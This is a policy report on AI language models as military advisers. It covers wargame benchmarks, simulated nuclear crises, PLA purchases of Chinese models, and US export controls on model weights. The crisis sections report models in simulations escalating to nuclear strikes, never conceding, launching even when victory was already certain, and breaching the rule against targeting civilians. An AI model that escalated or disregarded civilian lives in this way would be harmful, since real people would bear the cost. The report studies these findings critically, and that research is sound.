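*WARBENCH* has serious limits as a measure of military skill. The three AI models that marked the answers were also taking the test. They used checklists written by specialists in military law, and a comparison with human experts covered only 27 scenarios. Some models may also have recognised famous battles, and the strictest check for memorised text works only on open models. Above all, no human staff took the test, so nobody knows whether an experienced major would score higher or lower than 0.84.

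A model's advice may also become less acceptable as a war goes on, and a single plan might not show this. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for nations in 90 simulated conflicts, each lasting several turns. All three broke the legal rule against targeting civilians, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

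The study used older models in their ordinary commercial versions, again without human players for comparison. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. But the large gap between Llama and Gemini shows that an army's choice of model affects how much risk to civilians the advice carries.

### Models in a simulated crisis

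Planning a strike is different from deciding whether to make one. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used models that newer ones have long since replaced.

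In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The two sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

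The models reasoned in ways a strategist would recognise. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its announcements believable. Once a crisis reached nuclear signals, it mostly went further than it had announced. But no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves.

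Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because he counts every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, and two of the higher moves are threats against cities rather than attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an extreme move that an accident then escalated to all-out war.

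### Poor judgement, or playing to win?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. After each turn, the model that had made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a model that gained enough territory won. Threats against cities had little effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides another reason to use one. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the conditions for victory did not include civilian deaths.

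The stories given to the models also encouraged escalation. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence. A human player might also have escalated under those conditions. Payne had no human players, and he says such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with known patterns of human reasoning.

Yet the rules can't explain everything, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. In games against other models with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75 per cent. Claude won all its games without a deadline but a third of those with one.

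Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. The result is still a warning for real military staff. The island's regional commander has ten days to deliver supplies, and including that deadline in the prompt might change the model's advice even if nothing else had changed.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separates reasoning from values more clearly. Nine models advised an invented nation called Alpha in a game against a rival without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear weapon always won the game, and nobody could retaliate. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Each model faced three versions of the last round, with Alpha losing, level, or certain to win even without a nuclear launch.

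When asked in English, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when Alpha had effectively won. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. Launching was the correct answer in all three versions, given the goal in the prompt, so GPT-5.2 and Qwen did not miscalculate. They disregarded lives on the other side because the prompt gave those lives no weight.

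A human adviser would supply that weight without being told. The government using an AI adviser can decide whether it should do the same, but needs to know which kind it has. An adviser that takes a stated aim literally may be excellent at planning a convoy and dangerous in a crisis, where leaders seldom write down everything they care about. These experiments therefore show that a model may follow the wrong aim very competently, not that the models reason badly.

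If a model tends to recommend escalation, giving it to the PLA might make China's decisions worse, which would endanger the United States as well. Supporters of denial worry that China would get good military advice from the model. Supporters of agreed restraint also have reason to worry about bad advice, and the same model could give both, depending on the question.

### The same question, different answers

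Jensen and colleagues tested crisis advice with written scenarios instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models recommended a choice for a named country, such as the United States, China or Pakistan. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

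The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Most of these were threats. GLM-4.7, which had the highest rate, threatened nuclear force in 22 per cent of its answers and used it in about 1 per cent. Random picks from the five options would have been nuclear 40 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's, and the contrast between its results suggests that much of the escalation in his games came from the rewards and pressures built into them. The comparison isn't exact, because this test asked for a single recommendation, while the opponents in Payne's games could provoke each other over many turns.

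Two Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE and Z.ai's GLM, had the lowest and highest rates, respectively. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor predictor of how aggressive its advice will be.

The advice was also inconsistent. Models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers vary. But an officer who asks only once gets a confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Seven of the eight models made nuclear choices most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect North Korea's real position or only what people have written about it, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their method.

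The language a model uses can affect its decision as much as the facts do. In the version of Touchent's game where Alpha was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The language in which the model reasoned mattered more than the language of the question. When the question was in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and in 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese.

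Touchent ran each version only 30 times, and several other models nearly always launched in every language. The finding still matters for China because Touchent tested English, Japanese, French and Portuguese but not Chinese. An American test in English may be a poor guide to the advice the same model would give PLA staff working in Chinese.

### Predicting the opponent

Forecasts are easier to grade than strategies, because the next event shows whether they were right. Payne's models had to predict their opponent's move each turn, and he compared each prediction with the actual move on his numerical scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini.

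A margin of 50 points is wide. On Payne's scale, small border incursions score 50 and an all-out conventional war scores 100, so a prediction of the first would count as close even if the second happened. The figures show that the models could usually tell a conventional move from a nuclear one, but they don't show whether the models could tell a small incursion from an all-out conventional war.

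The models also mispredicted their opponents at critical moments. In one game, Claude was winning with a turn to spare and thought GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". It expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

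Both forecasts extended a pattern that had held until then. A real opponent who knows the other side uses a forecasting model could build up a harmless pattern on purpose and then break it. Every opponent in these games was another AI model, so the results can't show how well any of the models would predict a human government's actions.

### What American forces already use

Public records show that the US armed forces have bought AI for planning. Drinkall lists the main contracts up to July 2025. They include Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for drafting courses of action and analysing adversaries. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft, to build a planning system called Thunderforge for its commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon unit in charge said Thunderforge would draft operations plans and orders and automatically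 simulate courses of action. In June and July the Pentagon's AI office gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Denzel's first-hand account of planning with Claude at US Forces Japan is better evidence than a contract, because it confirms that a command used a commercial model for staff work. A contract shows what a government wanted, but not whether officers used the product or whether it improved their plans.

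The evidence about combat is less direct. Park and colleagues have no first-hand knowledge of Claude's reported role in the Maven Smart System, and in 2025 Drinkall could only infer that Maven used a language model. If Foreign Policy's account of AI in the Iran war is accurate, commanders trusted the software enough to use it in a major war. But they might have used it because it was fast, and the number of targets struck doesn't show whether they were the right ones.

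Armed forces probably know more than they publish. Park and colleagues note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's planning systems are, and that public tests of complete systems are rare. Outsiders therefore judge military AI mainly by how commercial models perform in invented scenarios. A model with classified data and a good link to a command system might do considerably better, while one working with damaged communications might do worse.

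### Why strategy is hard to score

AI military advice is harder to grade than arithmetic because, as Drinkall points out, strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. They depend on context and political aims, so two sensible governments could disagree about whether to hold an island without either making a clear mistake. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways, and each has drawbacks. The Air Force counted valid plans, Li and colleagues used a checklist, and Payne counted victories in a game whose rules he had written. Jensen and colleagues recorded what each model tended to recommend, without scoring it.

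A fixed score is misleading because the opponent can adapt. A test in which the neighbour's patrols never moved would rank the night runs to the island first, even though they are the wrong plan.

Even the outcome of a real operation is weak evidence of how good the advice was. An adviser may have been right to recommend sending a convoy that had a 60 per cent chance of getting through, even if it was sunk. If one adviser's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent, and each advises ten operations, the worse adviser has about a 41 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the better one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, an army would need to try each adviser on nearly 400 similar operations, which is more than any army fights.

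Nor can anyone observe what would have happened otherwise. If the government sends the convoy, it never learns how the airdrop would have gone.

Requiring advisers to state probabilities in advance solves part of the problem. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the convoy's true chance is 60 per cent, an adviser who says so will average 0.24 over many such cases, while one who says 85 per cent will average about 0.30. Advisers therefore do best on average by stating their uncertainty honestly. The method also works for political questions, such as whether an ally will agree to escort the ships. But it scores only forecasts, so an adviser could predict every event correctly and still recommend a war that wasn't worth fighting.

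### A fair test

A fair test of planning would give the same problems to experienced staffs working without a model, similar staffs working with one, and the model by itself. The organisers would assign people to the groups at random. The test would include both familiar and new problems, and everyone would start from the same raw data, so that no company could clean the data for its own product beforehand. Commanders would then judge the plans without knowing who had written them. This design would remove the main weaknesses of the Air Force's comparison.

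A team of officers would also play the enemy against each plan, responding freely as it unfolded, including by planting false reports. The organisers would play the same plan many times, because a single win could be luck, and would publish the average and worst results as well as the best. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating questions, shuffling the options, changing the country and checking whether the list of choices leaves out answers that a model would otherwise give. The Japanese result is a reason to change the language as well.

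To test judgement, the organisers should include some problems where the best advice is to wait, make a concession or ask for more information. They could run each problem twice, once with a full statement of what the government values and once with only the military aim. If a model recommends restraint in the first case and a nuclear strike in the second, its users will know that they must state their values every time. If it recommends the strike in both cases, even a careful briefing will not make it safe.

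The test would need repeating, because research on models goes out of date quickly. The models Jensen and colleagues tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were already old when they published in August 2026. None of the results here comes from a model released in autumn 2026. Stronger models wrote much better plans in *WARBENCH*, so the newest ones can probably plan better than these scores suggest. There is less reason to expect models to get steadily better at handling crises, because models of similar strength behaved very differently in them.

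The most useful comparison for deciding whether China should have access would be between staffs using the best American model and staffs using the best model China already has. Most published trials compare AI with people or rank models by score, which doesn't show how much better an army would fight if it switched from one model to the other. The Air Force already runs trials with staffs, software and timed problems. It could add an open Chinese model and an opponent free to choose its own moves to its next trial. The difference in results between staffs using the American model and those using the Chinese one would be the first direct measure of how much military benefit the United States can withhold by denying China access.

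## What China's military already has

Until someone runs such a trial, the best guide to what an American model would add is what the PLA already uses or has tried to buy. Purchase notices are the most reliable source on this. Companies' claims about their products are less reliable, and research papers mostly describe what researchers hope a model will do.

### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA publishes notices for many of its purchases, partly to attract commercial firms that have never worked for it. Researchers at Georgetown University have collected thousands of these notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026) reports which AI models and chips appear in the notices.

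They found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. In August 2025 one unit wanted a system built on DeepSeek that could translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another notice, the military requested DeepSeek for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and in a third, for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising hacking, that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models.

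The PLA's clearest requests for AI advice on operations and strategy came before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. One was for AI to help commanders of large operations with "programmatic planning" in response to major events at home and abroad. Another was for software that would record the time, place and circumstances of events and predict how they would develop. Others were for help with allocating resources and setting military objectives. Many more notices were about finding ships and submarines, which isn't advice but would produce information that a planning model needs.

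American chips also appear in the notices. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which US export rules restrict, for research on radar-type and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. These models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, so at the usual two bytes per parameter they fill about 204 gigabytes of memory together. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The laboratory therefore asked for far more memory than it needed to run one copy of each model, perhaps so that it could retrain them. Sixteen chips is still far fewer than the many thousands a company uses to train a frontier model.

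DeepSeek-70B is probably the model DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. If so, the laboratory was asking for an American model that a Chinese company had improved.

Some units have tried to rent computing power instead of buying it. In July 2024, one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, enough to keep 1,000 processor cores busy for about 14 months. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

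The newest notices come from a joint investigation by the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which reported in November. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA asked in October 2024 for the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The PLA probably expects to replace one model with another as better ones appear.

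The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu had a line of communication. Their report didn't describe any of the conversations, according to IANS.

### What a request does not prove

A request is even weaker evidence of use than a contract, because a company may never deliver the system. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell how far the PLA has adopted any of this technology. Most of the budgets in their collection were small and many of the deadlines were three to six months away, so the PLA was probably experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

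The collection could also lead readers to underestimate or overestimate what the PLA has. It contains only unclassified notices, so the PLA's best planning system, if there is one, may be missing. A unit may also ask for an ambitious system that no company can build. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations, because the notices are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually, given how sensitive they are.

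The notices do show that PLA units want Chinese commercial models and know which ones to ask for. That weakens any claim that the PLA would have no language model without American help. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published the weights of major models, so a unit could download one even if its contractor failed to deliver.

### DataExa's military model

The most direct claims that PLA staffs plan with a language model come from DataExa, a software firm in Xiamen that sells one. It launched the model, Tianji, in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere that relies heavily on the company's own material, lists Tianji's five functions as answering military questions, planning combat missions, allocating forces, optimising operations and compiling intelligence. Together these cover much of the staff work in the island example.

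By this account, one of the PLA's theatre commands (regional headquarters) uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport. A defence academy uses it to plan strikes on targets that must be hit quickly, and a command academy asks it questions such as how a certain tank performs at high altitude. DataExa's customers include the army, navy, air force and rocket force, and the Joint Staff Department, the centre of the PLA's operational planning.

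DataExa's customer list doesn't show what each customer bought. Besides Tianji, the company sells software for preparing data and running simulations. A customer on the list could be a headquarters that plans with Tianji every day or an academy that bought one training course. The only purchase record in the article is for a training platform that DataExa supplied to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defense Technology.

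DataExa's boldest claim is that a joint operations command centre used Tianji to cut the whole process of assessing a threat, assigning targets and assessing the damage to eight seconds. A cruise missile flying at 270 metres per second covers about two kilometres in that time, so the figure can't include the time most real strikes take. It is probably computing time, perhaps in a simulation. Neither this figure nor the US Air Force's claim of decisions made seven times faster shows whether the decisions were any good.

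The hardware claim is easier to believe. DataExa sells Tianji in sizes from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, and the 130-billion version appears to need six Huawei Ascend 910 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 260 gigabytes and the six chips provide 384, so a headquarters could run it on a small set of Chinese chips. American controls can make it harder for China to train better models but can hardly stop a Chinese headquarters from running one.

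Tianji can also work alongside DeepSeek and other models, so DataExa's customers don't have to rely on Tianji alone. In March 2026 DataExa added MilClaw, a military version of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. If the company can really connect such tools to PLA data, the connection may be more useful to a headquarters than the Tianji model.

### ChatBIT, an early attempt

In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA described ChatBIT, a military model that they had built on an American one. Some worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the team retrained Meta's Llama 13B, an early open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The team intended ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and answering questions.

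Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments that most models learn from. Llama 13B had learned from about a trillion, so if each military record contained 500 fragments, the records added 0.005 per cent. But her comparison is a little unfair, because developers normally use far less data to adapt a model than to train it from scratch. A small set can teach a model military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer, though it is much less likely to teach it how to judge a plan.

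The published tests don't settle whether ChatBIT can advise on military strategy. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that compare a model's wording with that of a reference answer. ChatBIT also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. An analyst might find that useful, but it is a very different task from choosing between a convoy and an airdrop. ChatBIT's researchers said they would explore strategic planning and command decisions later, and they didn't say whether anyone had put the model into service.

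Other Chinese researchers used Llama for narrower tasks. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC combined Llama 2 with a program that learned by trial and error to jam enemy radar. Cheung reports that adding Llama 2 raised the program's score in a simulation by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. Llama 2 chose the overall settings, and the other program made the split-second adjustments. An army could also divide planning work this way.

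Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the rule against people who already had the weights. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on AI. That argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because in the later notices the PLA mostly asks for Chinese models by name. ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA can do today, though it does give good reason to think that nobody can take back an open-weight model.

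### DeepSeek in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers turned to DeepSeek soon after its success in early 2025. That March, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using it for non-combat tasks while studying possible combat uses. By October, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* had counted dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts.

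Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders (BusinessWorld) but couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). Even Jamestown's higher count is a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. That share is a poor measure of DeepSeek's importance to the PLA, because most of the notices presumably have nothing to do with AI.

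In one paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed using DeepSeek to improve military command, and claimed that its design could cut the energy used in training by about 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4. According to another paper, DeepSeek is an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons rest on estimates. Electronic warfare specialists at the same university expect DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can adjust their tactics faster.

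Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider the R1 model too large for small autonomous craft and warn that the V3 model sometimes gives unstable or high-risk advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese military evaluators complain of small test samples and results that are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress. A headquarters can get around the size problem with bigger computers, but it would have to take the over-aggressive targeting seriously.

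In a July paper, researchers in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the PLA, wrote that the Chinese military uses its AI models mainly to answer questions and produce content, and that the models still perform considerably worse than foreign ones. They also said that the armed forces lack AI specialists and that experts hired from civilian companies lack military knowledge. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported their views in *중 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post article. The researchers were calling for more investment, which gave them a reason to stress the weaknesses, but they describe much the same office work as the August 2025 notice.

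Chinese state television gave a more impressive account. It reported that the air force had used an intelligent strike-planning system in a large exercise with dozens of formations. It said the system helped select targets, divide up the firepower and set the order of attack for coordinated strikes by more than 100 tactical units. State television has reason to impress its viewers, but both accounts could be true, because a strike-planning system needn't contain a language model. Older optimisation software can match weapons to targets, and the PLA may be good at that while its language models lag behind.

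American models have also reached Chinese military researchers indirectly. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that these researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. The PLA already gets some help from American models, so Washington is deciding whether it should get more, and faster.

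### Why the PLA may want advice more than other armies

China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and few of its serving officers have combat experience. Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the last two top commanders with substantial operational experience, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, came under investigation in January 2026. Their removal left the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with two members, Xi Jinping and a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Liu had run the Joint Staff Department, and as of August nobody had replaced him.

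Since the mid-2010s, the PLA's own newspapers have used the slogan "five incapables" to criticise commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. The editors may exaggerate these faults to make officers train harder. But Probasco and colleagues conclude that PLA leaders don't fully trust their officers' decisions, and that the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

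A language model could help with some of the five faults more than others. An order has a standard layout and a stated purpose, so a model can help an officer work out what a superior intends. It can also draft options for an operation and check whether the forces are available. Judging a confused situation and handling surprises are harder for a model. In the *WARBENCH* test, the models' scores fell sharply when intelligence reports were missing or contradicted each other. A model's advice would therefore be least reliable in some of the situations that PLA commanders are said to handle worst.

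An inexperienced officer may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. The US planners who worked with Claude in Japan compared many drafts and looked for where each one failed. A PLA officer who can't judge the situation without the model would probably not notice when the model's assessment was wrong. The PLA may gain more from a good adviser than other armies would, but a mediocre one may also be more dangerous to it.

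### Would the party listen?

An adviser is useful only if its user is willing to hear bad news. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, which places political officers alongside military commanders, and the party's top leader has just removed most of his generals. A staff officer whose model predicts that an invasion of Taiwan would fail might well not report it. The officer could also reword the question until the model gives a more welcome answer, which is easy because models give different answers to slightly different prompts.

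If units report every exercise as a success, a model trained on those reports will overestimate what the units can do. In his study of the PLA's official newspaper, Lim searched for articles that raise concerns about fabricated data, so the problem is at least familiar to the PLA. A better American model wouldn't solve it, and might make the inflated reports more persuasive by turning them into a well-argued plan.

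The PLA officially insists that human commanders have final authority over AI. Lim analysed more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles stating this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while coverage of AI as a whole grew 2.6-fold. Lim counted keywords and didn't interpret each article closely. He notes that an official newspaper can show the position the PLA has committed itself to, but not what its officers privately believe.

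Lim thinks Xi's purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's desire to control an army whose competence he doubts. If Lim is right, the PLA might rely on a model too much rather than too little. An officer who loses a ship after overruling the leader's preferred system will have to explain why, but can blame the system if he followed it. After such a thorough purge, many officers would follow the system to protect themselves, and human commanders' final authority would be mostly formal.

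None of this is unique to China. American officers also have careers to protect, and political leaders everywhere ignore advice they dislike. But the argument is a reason to doubt that an American model would improve Chinese decisions as much as it improves a test score. The doubt is weaker for routine planning, such as working out how much fuel a convoy needs, because the answer doesn't call anyone's loyalty into question.

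### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates put the model lag at about four to seven months, although they measure different things. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index of general ability, estimated that open models trailed the best models by about four months. That comparison doesn't separate China from the United States, but it is relevant to the PLA because its units can download open models from any country. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks only.

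In the newest estimate, from late 2026, 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of AI tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Based on computing power alone, researchers would have expected a lag of about 13 months. Chip controls widen the lag, while distillation narrows it. Chan told Congress in April that distillation can't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese companies have also made real advances of their own. He put the lag at "several months or more".

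None of these estimates measures military planning. A model that is six months behind at mathematics and programming can be a year behind, or level, at comparing courses of action. *WARBENCH* tests something closer to military planning, but nobody has converted DeepSeek's shortfall on that test into a lag in months.

A lag measured in months can also obscure the difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every year. A model six months behind can then complete tasks about 70 per cent as long. If the length doubles every four months, that model can complete tasks only about a third as long. So if progress sped up, Chinese models could stay six months behind while the practical difference grew.

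The lag between two countries' models also differs from the lag between the models their armies use. If a PLA unit needed nine months to approve a model that trailed American models by six months, its staff would be working with the equivalent of a 15-month-old American model. American staffs also have to wait for approval, especially on classified networks. If their approval took a year, the PLA staff would be only three months behind.

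### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose an American company finishes a new model in month 0, and China has nothing as good until month 6. Suppose a PLA headquarters needs 18 months to put such a model to work, including connecting it to maps and unit records, testing it and training the staff. With access, the headquarters could run the American model on its own machines from the first day. That assumption is generous, because a PLA staff could hardly trust its plans to an American company's servers. The six-month lag is close to published estimates, but the other figures are invented.

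| What holds the PLA back | Ready with access | Ready without access | Delay from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration has to wait for the better model | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Integration can start on a weaker model | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Good data are not ready until month 30 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |

If the headquarters can't begin until it has the better model, denying it that model delays it by the full six months. This could happen if existing Chinese models made so many mistakes that officers refused to work with them, or if the engineers had to start again with each new model.

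If the headquarters can start at once on a weaker model, most of the work, including staff training, is already under way when the better one arrives in month 6. Engineers can install the new model well before month 18, so denying access causes no delay. But in month 18 the headquarters can only use a model as good as the American model of month 12, whereas with access it could use the newest.

The available evidence suggests that the PLA started early rather than waiting. PLA units have been asking for Chinese models since at least October 2024, and the servers they sought in January 2026 had to run two different models. DataExa says its product can also use several models. This doesn't prove that the PLA can replace models easily, but its buyers and suppliers seem to be preparing to do so.

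If the Chinese model arrived in month 24, at the upper end of the lead that Anthropic hopes for, a headquarters that had started early would finish integration in month 18 and wait six months for the model. A 12-month lag would still cause no delay.

The benefit of denial also grows as the PLA gets better at integrating AI. Once a headquarters has connected its data and trained its staff, it lacks only the model. If this work is finished when a new American model comes out, access lets the headquarters use the model immediately, while denial makes it wait six months. Evidence that the PLA is bad at using AI therefore weakens the case for denial in the short term, but the case gets stronger if there is evidence that the PLA is improving. A headquarters that began work in March 2025 and needed 18 months would have been ready by September 2026, though nobody outside the PLA knows whether any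 headquarters has managed this.

If the obstacle is data, a better model changes little. Suppose the headquarters needs 30 months to collect honest exercise results, reliable ship records and enough sightings of American forces. If neither model speeds up that work, it will be ready in month 30 with either one. A strong model might help by cleaning up old records. If the American model, or an equally good Chinese one that arrived six months later, cut the remaining data work by 10 per cent, the headquarters would be ready after 27 months with access to the American model and 27.6 months without it, a difference of about 18 days.

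## Export law applied to AI models

To keep a model from the PLA for even six months, the US government needs a law that covers the model. Export law developed around machines, blueprints and computer code, and US officials have tried twice to extend it to AI. In January 2025 they issued a general rule on the weights of very large models. In June 2026 they restricted two named models, including their use over the internet. They have since dropped both measures. An older rule on arms exports mentions military advice, but the government isn't publicly known to have applied it to an AI model.

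### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, dealt mostly with chips but also contained the first American export control on model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a company would have needed a licence to send any country the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS would normally have refused a licence for China.

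An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At the training speed, 30,000 H100s would need about 96 days to reach the threshold. BIS believed no model had yet crossed it but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the largest published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer operations without a licence. This made sense, because controlling models weaker than the free alternative would protect very little. But it also let any developer weaken the control by publishing a large enough model.

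Even in force, the rule would have restricted only one of a rival's routes to a model, the transfer of its weights. It did not cover hosted access. American companies that keep their weights secret had little wish to send them to China anyway, and a licensing requirement would not have stopped hackers from stealing them. The rule would have mattered most when an American company wanted to run its model in a data centre in a third country. It also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips, so a French developer might have needed Washington's permission to send its own model to Brazil.

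BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told enforcement officers to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The classification for weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that restricted rented compute (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

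### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country, including to foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while a smaller group of customers had Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

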